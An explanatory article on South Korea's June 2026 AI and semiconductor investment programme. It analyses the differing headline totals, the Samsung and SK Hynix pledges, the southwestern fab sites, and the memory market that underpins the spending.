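# South Korea's $880 billion AI and semiconductor investment plan of June 2026

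## What South Korea announced and how the plan came about

The Three Mega Projects are a South Korean industrial programme for semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines such as robots and factory equipment. President Lee Jae Myung announced the programme on 29 June 2026 at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul. Lee Jae-yong, chairman of Samsung Electronics, and Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which includes the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, stood beside him. Their two groups are to spend most of the money. The press puts the total at $880 billion. *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) traces that figure to Bloomberg, which counted 1,350 trillion won. The presidential office's own article, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), gives 1,558 trillion won.

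Samsung and SK Hynix are to spend 800 trillion won (about $519 billion) on two memory plants each in the southwest, the region around Gwangju and the Jeolla provinces, also called Honam. SK, the energy and retail group GS and the internet company Naver are to invest 550 trillion won in data centres. The three companies aim for 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in a first phase and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, according to Yi (2026) in *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub*. The government wants South Korea to rank first in the world in physical AI by 2030 but gave no investment figure for it. Its most concrete promise is to put at least 1,000 AI robots a year into factories, which Ahn Se-jun (안, 2026) reports from the ministries' outline in *서남권 800조원 등 전례 없는 투자*.

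Nearly all of this money comes from the companies. At the ceremony, the president bowed to both chairmen, called them "national heroes" and conceded that the investment decisions were theirs to make. He also answered critics who accused the government of "twisting companies' arms". *Lee vows to complete 'Korean-style AI industrial revolution' led by regions* (Moon Hye-hyeon, 2026) reports that he described the government's job in his speech as providing enough infrastructure and tax relief for companies to invest without losing out. The 800 trillion won is therefore a statement of intent by two listed companies, which can slow work on a plant if memory prices fall.

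### Fabs, memory and gigawatts

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across. Machines lay down, pattern and etch layers of material in hundreds of steps, which can take months. The process needs nearly dust-free air and extremely pure water, and a power cut of even a few minutes can ruin the wafers being processed. This is why electricity and water supply matter in debates about where to build a fab.

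What Samsung's memory business and SK Hynix chiefly make is DRAM, the fast working memory of computers. A DRAM chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every bit many times a second, and it forgets everything when the power goes off. (The companies also make NAND flash, which is slower and keeps its contents.)

For AI, the difficulty is moving data from memory to the processor fast enough. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and the processor has to read the ones it needs from memory to produce each new word. If a model uses 70 billion parameters per word, at one byte each, the processor has to read 70 gigabytes per word. An ordinary memory module delivers roughly 50 gigabytes a second, so the reading alone would take about 1.4 seconds per word, however fast the processor could calculate.

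High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens this wait. The manufacturer stacks eight or more thinned DRAM chips, connects them with vertical wires through the silicon, and places the stack a few millimetres from the AI processor. The short distance allows a thousand or more data lines, compared with 64 in an ordinary module. A recent stack delivers more than 1,000 gigabytes a second, so a processor with eight stacks could read those 70 gigabytes in under a hundredth of a second. Real systems serve many users with each reading, which reduces the reading time per user for ordinary memory too, but HBM's speed advantage is still large enough that makers of the leading AI processors use it.

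Stacking is part of packaging, the stage after the wafer is complete, when a company cuts out the chips, stacks and connects them, and encloses them. Packaging is a cheap last step for a simple chip, but it is much of the difficulty in making HBM. Samsung's chairman gave packaging as the reason for expanding HBM production at Cheonan and Onyang, in the central Chungcheong region.

Samsung and SK Hynix supply the memory, but the dominant AI processors are American-designed graphics processors. The government hopes to win part of the processor business with NPUs, which are built almost entirely for the arithmetic of AI models. NPUs are less flexible than graphics processors but can use less power for the same work. Ahn reports that the ministries want Korean NPUs to capture the market for inference, which means running models after they have been trained. FuriosaAI, a Korean company that designs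 NPUs, attended the briefing.

Builders measure a data centre's size in gigawatts, the electric power it can draw, because power limits how many processors it can run. The newest Korean nuclear reactors produce about 1.4 gigawatts each. At full load, the first phase would use the output of six such reactors, and the 18.4 gigawatts planned for 2035 would take the output of thirteen.

### One production base around Seoul

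South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix together make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, as Kim Tong-Hyung (2026) notes in *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*, and the core of that production is in Gyeonggi, the province surrounding Seoul. *300 trillion won, creating the world's largest 'high-tech system semiconductor cluster'* (smartcity.go.kr, 2023), a government plan from March 2023, lists the existing sites as Giheung, Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek and Icheon, and proposes adding five fabs in Gyeonggi by 2042 with 300 trillion won of private money. The largest construction sites today are at Yongin, south of Seoul, where Samsung and SK Hynix are each building a complex.

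Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said on 29 June that relying on a single base around Seoul "is no longer sufficient" because power and water there are limited. The president said the same of Yongin and Pyeongtaek. The climate and energy ministry has promised 15 gigawatts of power and 1.5 million tonnes of water a day for the Yongin fabs alone, according to Lee Han-eol (이, 2026), in *서남권 반도체 공장에 전력 6.3GW·용수 65만톤 적기 공급*. The 15 gigawatts is nearly as much as the power for all the data centres in the plan, and the region already has to supply the capital.

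Another argument for the plan is that spreading fabs across regions reduces risk, which would hold even if Gyeonggi had power to spare. Jeon Hwa-pyeong (전, 2026), in *정부, 서남권에 메모리 팹 4기 구축*, compares the plan with the approach of TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. TSMC has fabs in the north, centre and south of Taiwan so that no single local failure stops all production.

Kim Jung-kwan's own case was mostly about growth and competition. Park Ji-eun's *산업장관 "서남권에 800조원 투자"* (박, 2026) reports his speech, in which he said South Korea's potential growth rate, the pace its economy can sustain, had fallen to about 1 percent and would reach zero on the present trend. He said the only way to pull ahead of competitors was to build fabs faster. Ministers usually combine the argument for speed with the argument for a second region, but the two are separate, since a government that cared only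 about speed might well have spent everything on finishing Yongin.

### From the "AI highway" to the June briefing

Most of the ideas were a year old by then. On 17 June 2025, two weeks into Lee's presidency, the committee that served as his transition team published a growth strategy centred on an "AI highway", which would link one very large AI cluster in the middle of the country to smaller centres for particular industries elsewhere. Asia Business Daily reported that the committee classed data centres as social overhead capital, alongside roads and ports, and tied AI investment to a target of 3 percent potential growth. Two days before the strategy came out, SK Group had presented plans to build the country's largest AI data centre with Amazon Web Services in an industrial complex at Ulsan, on the southeast coast. Daum News' *South Korea to pour $735 bn into developing sovereign AI* put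 the joint investment at several trillion won. The first phase announced a year later costs roughly a hundred times as much.

On 20 June 2025, Lee met Chey and the heads of several AI companies in Ulsan. According to the headline of Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Holds AI Roundtable in Ulsan*, the message he took from the meeting was that advanced industry is possible in the provinces. That August the government adopted what it called the "AI Grand Transformation" as national policy, with 30 leading projects for companies, public bodies and citizens, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Commitment to AI Grand Transformation*. The government also set up the National Growth Fund, a pool of 150 trillion won in public and private money for strategic industries.

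The government announced a separate strategy for semiconductors on 10 December 2025. *Leap to Become World's No. 2 in Semiconductors* (Financial News, 2025) puts it at more than 700 trillion won of investment and ten new fabs by 2047. Public research funding was much smaller, at 1.27 trillion won for AI chips by 2030 and 216 billion won for next-generation memory by 2032. The strategy also included a "southern belt", in which Gwangju would do advanced packaging, Busan would make power semiconductors (chips that switch and convert electricity) and Gumi would supply materials and parts. The government said that from then on it would designate new high-tech industrial complexes only outside the capital region. Lee asked the companies to look to the south, where renewable energy is plentiful, but they had not yet promised to build a memory fab there.

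Six months later, at a press conference on 8 June 2026 marking his first year in office, Lee promised a large investment project that would mean "a fundamental transformation of our growth strategy" (Lee, 2026, *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference*, official translation). Two days later his policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, published the reasoning on Facebook under the name "Project Trinity". He wrote that a country with only chips sells parts, one with only a power grid rents out servers, and one with only factories makes hardware to other people's orders. A country's position changes, he argued, when it has all three and connects them. The post, summarised by Moon Hye-hyeon (2026) in *Project Trinity*, is the clearest statement of the theory behind the plan.

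Kim Yong-beom made the case for the investment on 24 June at a forum of the Kwanhun Club, an association of senior journalists. He asked whether the boom in chips and AI was an ordinary business cycle or the start of a structural change that would lift the country's growth path, and said a structural change would require a different response. *김용범 "국가 부유해지는데 일부 국민, 성장서 멀어져"* (Moon Jang-won (문), 2026) reports that he put power grids, data centres, computing infrastructure, manufacturing clusters and training in the same class as the Seoul–Busan motorway, which began industrialisation, and the broadband network, which made the country an IT power. He said the government therefore had to lay the foundation through "preemptive investment that is aggressive enough to transform South Korea's industrial map", as IANS's *S. Korea calls for aggressive investment in AI infrastructure* (2026) renders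 it in English. The state could afford to consider this because chip profits were increasing its revenue. Kim expected the year's excess tax revenue to exceed the 25 trillion won of a supplementary budget that the government had already drawn up.

His answers on chips were more specific. Financial News' *Semiconductor investment talks in Honam and Chungcheong nearing conclusion... Yongin plan unchanged* (2026) reports his argument for a second cluster. SK Hynix had planned to complete its fourth Yongin fab in 2044 but now needed it by 2034. Samsung's programme ran to 2048 but would probably have to finish by 2034 or 2035. After that, the capital region would have no land left and no way to supply more power or water. A fab takes seven to eight years to build. If the companies waited for Yongin to fill up before looking for another site, the next fabs would come far too late, so work had to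 start at once.

Each step follows from the last, but the argument depends on the first, that demand for memory requires the whole of Yongin ten years early. If it does not, the land there lasts longer and the second site can wait. Kim offered no demand forecast in that answer, only the companies' revised dates. He also insisted that nobody was moving Yongin's fabs to the provinces. When the moderator asked whether companies would instead bring forward facilities planned for later and build them in Honam, he replied that this was "the principle we should follow", according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom backs Samsung and SK's semiconductor move to Honam* (2026). On that reading, Samsung and SK Hynix would eventually have wanted the capacity of some of the four southwestern fabs anyway, but later and in a different place.

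By then, newspapers were reporting leaked figures. Maeil Business Newspaper expected Samsung alone to invest more than 1,000 trillion won. On the morning of the briefing, the Korea Economic Daily reported that Samsung and SK would invest as much as 2,000 trillion won over ten years and that each would build four to five fabs around Gwangju. *Samsung, SK reportedly to invest $1.3 trillion over 10 years* (Kang and Kim, 2026) relays both reports, which neither company had confirmed. Kim Yong-beom also raised expectations on 26 June, when he told a popular talk show that the first reaction would be "Is this real?" and denied that the government had made up the figures (Sung, 2026, *Kim Yong-beom, after meeting Kim Eo-jun, says*). Each company ultimately announced two fabs in the southwest, about half the number the Korea Economic Daily had reported.

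### What was new

The sites at Yongin, the wish to develop the south and the idea of data centres as public infrastructure all predate June 2026. Combining three industries in one programme was new, at least as policy. Caixin Global's *South Korea bets on chips and AI in sweeping industrial push* (2026) describes the intended cycle, in which factories produce data, data centres use it to train AI, and factories and robots then use the AI. Kim Yong-beom had connected chips to this cycle, reasoning that domestic data centres would give Korean chipmakers a place to test new memory, packaging and inference chips under real conditions.

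Some of the links between the projects are stronger than others. Robots need training data from factories, and a maker of NPUs with few customers needs somebody to run its chips at scale. But Samsung and SK Hynix already sell HBM to the largest buyers in the world, and were reporting record profits before construction began on the 8.4-gigawatt first phase of the data centres. The chip plants could therefore succeed even if the other two projects failed, while the NPU makers seem less likely to do well without the data centres.

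The plan also speeds up construction. The government wants to double DRAM capacity within five years, so Samsung will build its fifth and sixth production lines at Pyeongtaek at the same time instead of one after the other, which saves three to four years. At Yongin, SK Hynix's last fab is due 12 years earlier than planned and Samsung's seven years earlier. Park Ji-young (박, 2026) gives these figures in *3S 전략으로 초격차 유지*, and Ahn gives the same ones for Yongin. Jeon, however, applies the three to four years to Yongin, and Dina applies the 12 years to the new fabs in the southwest, which cannot be right because those fabs had no earlier schedule. The ministries' figures also do not quite match the dates Kim Yong-beom had given five days before, which imply a gain of ten years for SK Hynix and 13 or 14 for Samsung.

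The largest change was geographic. Gwangju, which in December was to package chips, became in June the leading candidate for Samsung's next fabs. Packaging went to Chungcheong with 81 trillion won, and the southeast kept materials, parts and equipment. Samsung's chairman explained the choice by Gwangju's electricity, water, workforce and incentives, and said that faster investment at the existing sites had forced the company to prepare a new one sooner. The southwest is also the political base of Lee's Democratic Party, which has influenced the argument over the site ever since. Neither company gave a date for completing the southwestern fabs, though Chey mentioned that SK Hynix had needed nine years to establish its main cluster in Gyeonggi.

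## What the $880 billion counts

The $880 billion combines 800 trillion won for the four memory fabs in the southwest with 550 trillion won for the first phase of data centres, both figures from the June briefing. Together they make the 1,350 trillion won that Bloomberg reported. The Next Web's *South Korea bets $880bn to win the AI era* (2026) describes the total as spending over a decade, but the two parts have different timetables. According to Bae's *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (2026), the data-centre money covers the years through 2029. Asia Media Centre's *OTR* (2026) gives the mid-2030s as the target for completing the fabs, though neither chipmaker named a date of its own in June.

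The sum covers 8.4 of the 18.4 gigawatts of data centres planned for 2035. Bae puts the cost of the full 18.4 gigawatts at more than 1,000 trillion won, which would raise the total to at least 1,800 trillion won, or nearly $1.2 trillion. The sum excludes robots, because the government gave no investment figure for them. It also excludes the fabs around Seoul, where Samsung and SK Hynix expect to spend far more than in the southwest.

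The source of the 800 trillion won is not entirely clear. According to Reuters' *South Korea unveils US$576 billion megaprojects to dominate AI, chip market* (2026), the two chipmakers will invest it "with suppliers". But each company has announced 400 trillion won of its own, which accounts for the full amount without suppliers. The dollar figure also depends on the exchange rate. At the rate Reuters used on 7 August, when it converted 54.3 trillion won to $38.3 billion, the same 1,350 trillion won would be worth about $950 billion.

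### Six totals for one plan

Other totals appeared within days, and they differ mostly in what they include. Bae's article gives 881 trillion won, which is 800 trillion for the four fabs plus 81 trillion for HBM packaging in Chungcheong. Reuters' $576 billion may be the same sum, though it converts to about 890 trillion won at the rate Reuters used for the 800 trillion.

Samil PwC's *Q&A로보는 ‘3대메가프로젝트’* (2026), a guide from the accounting group's Korean arm, reaches 1,461 trillion won by adding the first phase of data centres and 30 trillion won for research on next-generation chips. This is probably the best total for the programme itself, because readers can check every part of it.

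The government's own 1,558 trillion won is 97 trillion higher, and no project accounts for the difference. The likely explanation is that officials added up regions instead of projects. Theresia connects the sum with "three provincial regions", which Say Hi Korean's *정부, 반도체·피지컬 AI·AI 데이터센터에 1558조 원 투자* (2026) names in Korean as Honam, Chungcheong and Yeongnam, the southeast. A briefing from Pusan National University's semiconductor institute, Lee (2026), in *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑*, gives 896 trillion won for the southwest and 392 trillion for Chungcheong. Asia Media Centre gives 270 trillion for the southeast. The three add up to exactly 1,558. (The Pusan briefing has 312 trillion for the southeast, but that includes 42 trillion from Hyundai Motor, and without Hyundai it is 270 again.)

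If the government arrived at its figure that way, the figure includes a good deal of investment that has little to do with AI. Chungcheong's 392 trillion won includes displays, batteries and 2 trillion won from the drugmaker Celltrion. The southeast's total includes 55 trillion won from Hanwha, a group active there in shipbuilding, defence and aerospace. Although larger than the headline figure, the government's total would also omit the 2.4-gigawatt data centre that GS plans at Donghae, because Gangwon province is outside all three regions. That data centre accounts for more than a quarter of the first phase's capacity.

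Financial News' *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones* (2026) reports that in July the government gave another figure, about 957 trillion won of expected private investment, without a breakdown. One combination of chip projects outside the capital region adds up to that amount: 800 trillion won for the southwestern fabs, 56 trillion for Samsung's HBM plants, 100 trillion for SK Hynix at Cheongju and 1 trillion for the packaging company Amkor. If this is how the government reached the figure, it covers only chips, although the article applies it to all three projects.

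*South Korea unveils massive tech projects* (Yang, 2026) gives the highest total, nearly 5,000 trillion won ($3.25 trillion). Samil PwC puts this total at 4,755 trillion won, counting everything the Samsung and SK groups have announced for South Korea, including some existing investment. The company plans include most of the money in the smaller totals, so adding them to those totals would count that money twice.

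| Total, trillion won | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 881 | Southwestern fabs (800), HBM packaging (81) | Data centres, robots, fabs around Seoul |
| 957 | No breakdown; fits chip projects outside the capital region | Probably data centres and robots |
| 1,350 | Southwestern fabs (800), first phase of data centres (550) | Packaging, second phase of data centres, robots, fabs around Seoul |
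| 1,461 | The 1,350, HBM packaging (81), chip research (30) | Second phase of data centres, robots, fabs around Seoul |
| 1,558 | Apparently the southwest (896), Chungcheong (392) and the southeast (270) | Fabs around Seoul, data centres in Gangwon |
| 4,755 | Samsung group (2,655), SK Group (2,100) | Other companies, public money |

### What Samsung told its shareholders

On the afternoon of the briefing, Samsung Electronics published a fair disclosure, a notice that gives all investors the same information at the same time. The disclosure, *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), sets out a "domestic investment vision for 2026–2040" of about 2,450 trillion won. About 2,100 trillion of this is for semiconductors, including 1,650 trillion for Yongin and the existing chip complexes and 400 trillion for Gwangju. The remaining 50 trillion or so for semiconductors roughly matches the 56 trillion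 won that BNN Bloomberg's *Key facts on South Korea’s three chip and AI ‘mega projects’* (2026) lists for HBM plants at Cheonan and Onyang.

Samsung's form has a dash in place of the date of the board resolution and another under risk factors, and it gives no date for a progress report. Samsung calls the plan "a guideline for reference based on the current market conditions" and adds that it may change with the market or the company's business. The form lists Gwangju as "Development of a global advanced semiconductor cluster", without a number of fabs or separate dates, and does not oblige Samsung to build there.

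The period begins on 1 January 2026, six months before the announcement. The total presumably includes whatever Samsung spent in those months on production lines already under construction in Korea.

The Samsung group's 2,655 trillion won is broader still. According to NSP News' *Samsung, To Invest KRW 2,655 Trillion in Future Industries in Korea* (2026), it includes solar power and hydrogen in Honam, a solid-state battery factory at Ulsan and shipbuilding at Geoje. It also includes 2,030 trillion won for the clusters at Pyeongtaek and Yongin, whereas the filing lists 1,650 trillion won for Yongin and all existing chip sites. The 380 trillion won difference is nearly as large as the whole Gwangju pledge. The group may have counted its other businesses around Seoul under the same heading, but neither document explains the difference.

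### SK's 2,100 trillion won

SK's pledge combines commitments from two companies with very different financial resources. SK Hynix plans to invest 1,100 trillion won in chips, and SK Telecom about 1,000 trillion won in 15 gigawatts of data centres, according to Financial News' *A staggering 4,700 trillion won* (2026).

The chip half consists of 600 trillion won for Yongin, 100 trillion for Cheongju and 400 trillion for the southwest. Song (2026) reports in *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won in Yongin, Cheongju* that SK Hynix will spend in phases, depending on demand and on long-term contracts with customers. The company plans to pay with cash generated by its business, and to adjust the size and timing of the investment as the market changes. BNN Bloomberg adds that each stage in the southwest needs board approval.

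SK Telecom could not pay for its half out of its own business. The mobile operator had sales of about 18 trillion won in 2024, and 1,000 trillion won by 2035 means roughly 100 trillion a year. According to BNN Bloomberg's summary of its filing, the company was considering raising funds from global technology companies and overseas capital. SK therefore hopes to raise most of the 1,000 trillion won from others, and the pledge depends on investors who had not signed anything in June.

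Chey Tae-won expects the group's domestic investment to average more than 100 trillion won a year for a decade, BNN Bloomberg reports. This figure is easier to reconcile with the group's size. It comes to somewhat more than 1,000 trillion won in total, about half of the 2,100 trillion. The other half would have to come from outside investors or be invested after the decade ends.

### Old money and public money

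Much of the company total predates June. The Korea Times' *SK hynix adds $15 bil. investment to Yongin cluster* (2026) reported in February that SK Hynix was building its first Yongin fab as part of a 600 trillion won plan for four fabs. The June announcement includes the same four fabs at the same price, but on an earlier schedule. Song's *SK hynix’s Kwak No-jeong* (2026) divides the 100 trillion won for Cheongju into 80 trillion for M17, a NAND flash plant, and 20 trillion for a packaging plant called P&T7. RTTNews' *SK Hynix to invest 19 tln won* had already reported the packaging plant at 19 trillion won, with construction due to begin in April 2026. Without the four fabs and the packaging plant, about 480 trillion of SK Hynix's 1,100 trillion won is left.

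The totals near $880 billion probably include P&T7 as well. Samil PwC attributes the 81 trillion won for HBM packaging to both chipmakers, and Samsung's share is 56 trillion. SK Hynix's 20 trillion for P&T7 would account for most of the remaining 25 trillion.

Earlier projects are harder to separate from later additions in Samsung's 1,650 trillion won, because the filing does not break them out. The total covers Yongin, for which the March 2023 plan on smartcity.go.kr already included 300 trillion won, and the fifth production line at Pyeongtaek, which the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes lists as part of a Samsung group pledge from late 2025. Reuters' *SK Hynix to spend $64 billion on memory chip plants* (2026) also notes that the two chipmakers' combined $2.1 trillion includes existing projects.

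The 800 trillion won for the southwest is the clearest case of something new, although mainly its location is new. Kang-Kook Lee, an economist at Ritsumeikan University quoted by Asia Media Centre, thinks Samsung and SK Hynix were probably planning to add capacity anyway. This agrees with Kim Yong-beom's remark in June about bringing later facilities forward. The investment may still be worth a great deal to Gwangju, but the net addition for the country is 800 trillion won minus whatever the companies would otherwise have spent elsewhere in Korea.

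Public money is a very small part of the plan, whichever total is used. The only public item in Samil PwC's total of 1,461 trillion won is 30 trillion won for research, about 2 percent, which the government plans to spend over 15 years. The state also pays for some supporting infrastructure. Financial News (2026) lists 127.7 billion won in planned government spending on water facilities for industrial complexes in the southwest and Chungcheong.

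### The pledges as yearly spending

Spread evenly over 15 years, Samsung's 2,450 trillion won is 163 trillion a year, including 140 trillion for chips. By comparison, Samsung's capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment, was 52.7 trillion won in 2025, including 47.5 trillion for chips, according to its *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026). Samsung expects to spend 84.4 trillion in 2026, including about 76.8 trillion for chips, according to *三星电子Q3营收再创新高* (鲍, 2026).

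To keep the pledge, Samsung would have to invest in chips at an average of almost twice this year's rate until 2040. The increase in South Korea would have to be even larger, because this year's capital spending is worldwide and includes a plant in Taylor, Texas, while the pledge covers only South Korea.

Samsung would need a smaller increase in spending if the 2,450 trillion won includes research. Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026) reported in March that Samsung planned to spend more than 110 trillion won in 2026 on chip capacity and research together. On that basis, it would need to raise its yearly spending by about half. The filing does not define "investment", so in 2040 Samsung could choose whichever definition suited it.

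Samsung currently has the cash to invest. In the second quarter of 2026, its capital spending was 14.1 trillion won, 31.5 percent below what analysts had expected, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was 91 trillion won (S&P Global, 2026). Its operating profit in the third quarter was 107.4 trillion won, up from 12.2 trillion a year earlier (鲍). Samsung could pay for a year of the pledge with about two quarters of profit at this level, but profits at the year-earlier level would fall far short.

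SK Hynix gave no end date for its 1,100 trillion won. Spending would average 110 trillion won a year over ten years, the horizon Chey used, or about 73 trillion over 15. The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion* reports that the company expects to spend in the high 40 trillions in 2026. Annual spending would have to more than double from that level to meet the ten-year schedule, or rise by about half to meet the 15-year one. In October SK Hynix told investors that its 2027 investment would be considerably larger than this year's and would be made in stages, according to 문.

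### How to tell a pledge from a commitment

The June announcements did not bind anyone to build the southwestern fabs. They gave only a loose target of the mid-2030s and identified no document that would show that the money was spent. The location was also provisional, with Samsung calling Gwangju a "candidate site" and SK speaking of a place that met its requirements.

SK Hynix's decision of 25 February on its first Yongin fab is a good example of the alternative. According to BizHanKook's *SK Hynix to Invest an Additional 21.6 Trillion Won in Yongin*, the board approved 21.6081 trillion won for the second to sixth phases of the clean room, the nearly dust-free hall where a fab makes its chips. The company is to spend the money between 1 March 2026 and 31 December 2030. The disclosure specifies a building, an amount and a deadline, so anyone can check in 2031 whether SK Hynix did what it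 said.

On 7 August SK hynix's board approved two more plants. Song (2026), in *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju*, reports 35.2 trillion won for the second Yongin fab, where construction is to start in July 2027 and the first clean room is due in June 2029. M17 at Cheongju gets 19.1 trillion won, with construction to start in February 2027 and a clean room due in December 2028. Together with the 31 trillion won approved in stages for the first Yongin fab, the total is about 85 trillion won, or 8 percent of the 1,100 trillion, and none of it is for the southwest.

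These approvals cover a little under a quarter of each fab's expected cost. The board approved 19.1 trillion of the 80 trillion won planned for M17. It approved 35.2 trillion won for the second Yongin fab, where the 600 trillion won planned for four fabs implies an average of 150 trillion each. Most of the rest is presumably for equipment. SK Hynix says it will build first, then add clean rooms and machines as customers need them. If the same proportion held in the southwest, a decision to build all four fabs would commit less than 200 trillion of the 800 trillion won.

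A board resolution for a named site in the southwest would therefore be the first real evidence that a company will invest the money, though the company could still revise the plan. Actual spending will appear later, in the annual accounts. Samsung reports capital spending by business, not by location, so its figures will show whether chip investment is rising towards 140 trillion won a year but not how much went to Gwangju. For SK Telecom's data centres, the evidence to look for is a signed contract with an outside investor.

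### What became of earlier pledges

Earlier Korean pledges have a mixed record, but it does not justify assuming that companies always spend less than they promise. In June 2024 SK Hynix pledged 103 trillion won over five years, or about 21 trillion a year, according to Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Invests 103 Trillion Won Over 5 Years*. The company is now spending more than twice that annual rate, and its spending in 2026 and 2027 alone should approach or exceed the full 103 trillion. The pledge turned out too low because demand for AI memory grew quickly.

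Samsung's previous pledge was less ambitious than it sounded, because the group in effect promised to keep spending at the rate its largest company had already reached. In November 2025, soon after President Lee met the heads of the large business groups, the Samsung group pledged 450 trillion won over five years for research and new production lines, according to cnyes. That is 90 trillion a year. Bloomberg reported that Samsung Electronics was raising its investment by 22 percent to 110 trillion won in 2026, which implies that it spent about 90 trillion in 2025. Seven months after the pledge, the group announced the 2,655 trillion won, which covers the same years, so probably nobody will ever establish whether it kept the earlier pledge.

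Government packages are hard to audit for the same reason. When a new plan absorbs an old one before the old plan's deadline, there is no final date on which to compare the promise with the result. The Next Web lists a $450 billion chip plan from 2021 and a $400 billion package from 2023, and the 300 trillion won cluster near Seoul from March 2023 is now part of Samsung's 1,650 trillion won.

SK Hynix has also cut its investment plans quickly after a downturn in the memory market. In October 2022, it reported that its quarterly operating profit had fallen 60 percent from a year earlier to 1.66 trillion won. It announced the same day that it would cut the next year's investment by more than half, according to Park's *'Earnings Shock' SK Hynix Q3 Operating Profit Down 60%*.

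## Whether there will be buyers for the memory chips

A company that starts building a memory fab today won't sell chips from it for at least two or three years. SK Hynix's second Yongin fab, for example, gets its first clean room two years after construction starts. DRAM prices can double or halve in much less time. DRAM chips from different makers are largely interchangeable, so a company cannot keep its price up just by building less itself. If the market has room for one more fab and three companies each build one, prices fall for all of them. A company that stays out gets the same low price and loses market share, so the companies tend to expand together.

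The resulting glut clears slowly because most of a memory chip's cost is the building and the machines. Once a company has paid for those, it makes sense to keep them running as long as the price of chips covers materials, power and wages.

The last downturn came after households and companies had stocked up on computers during the pandemic. In the third quarter of 2022, Samsung's sales fell by less than 2 percent from the previous quarter, but its operating profit fell 23 percent to 10.8 trillion won, according to Han's *Samsung Electronics Posts Q3 Revenue of 76 Trillion KRW*. In 2023, Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won and SK Hynix lost nearly 8 trillion. Memory makers such as SK Hynix cut investment, and the machines they did not order in 2022 and 2023 probably explain part of the 2026 shortage.

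### A boom made of higher prices

Global DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in two Evertiq articles, *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Higher prices account for nearly all of the increase. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that shipments grew only about 4 percent over the year, so the average price must be about four and a half times what it was.

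Costs rose far less, so most of the extra revenue became profit. In the third quarter, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80 percent (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung's chip division made 106.5 trillion won on sales of 147.1 trillion and accounted for about 99 percent of the company's operating profit. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than the 85 trillion its board has approved so far for the new fabs at Yongin and Cheongju.

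South Korea now depends on these prices too. Chip exports reached $63 billion in November 2026, up 265 percent from a year earlier, and made up 51.8 percent of all exports, according to *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026). A year earlier, the share was about 28 percent. If chip exports returned to their November 2025 level and nothing else changed, total exports would fall by more than a third.

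Prices are still rising, but more slowly. At the start of 2026 TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) to rise 90 to 95 percent in a single quarter, as the trade publication I-Connect007 reported. For the fourth quarter it expects 10 to 15 percent. Evertiq attributes the slowdown to long-term contracts, which now cap prices on nearly half of all purchases, and to PC and phone makers, which can hardly absorb further increases. For 2027 TrendForce expects rises of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 in the second and 0 to 5 in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would then be 8 to 31 percent higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Counterpoint does not forecast a fall either, and expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

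The shortage is harder to measure. SK Hynix told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. That can hardly be true of the whole market, because SK Hynix expects its own DRAM shipments to grow by about 25 percent in the fourth quarter. Han's sources may be describing what is left for smaller buyers after cloud companies take their share.

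### Samsung catches up in HBM

Until recently SK Hynix dominated HBM. In mid-2025 it sold around three-fifths of the world's supply, much of it to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors. Samsung, which had struggled to get its chips through Nvidia's tests, sold less than a fifth, behind the American maker Micron.

The gap closed with HBM4, the current generation. Samsung began mass production in February 2026, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*. SK Hynix followed in the third quarter, its finance chief said on the earnings call reproduced by 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. By then HBM4 made up 60 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue, while SK Hynix expected it to overtake the older HBM3E only in the fourth quarter. Samsung believes it has reached its target of an HBM share as high as its DRAM share, which is about 38 percent,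 according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. If Micron still has the fifth or so of the market it had in 2025, SK Hynix would have roughly 40 percent, nearly level with Samsung. This rough estimate rests on Samsung's own account of its position.

SK Hynix is still Nvidia's largest memory supplier, according to 叶's *韩国绑定美国AI产业链*. Samsung's most prominent new partner is Broadcom, which designs custom AI processors for cloud companies. The first systems built around Nvidia's Vera Rubin and AMD's MI455X processors began shipping in the third quarter, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. Both processors use HBM4. Samsung has sold all the HBM it can make in 2027, and SK Hynix has agreed on 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers.

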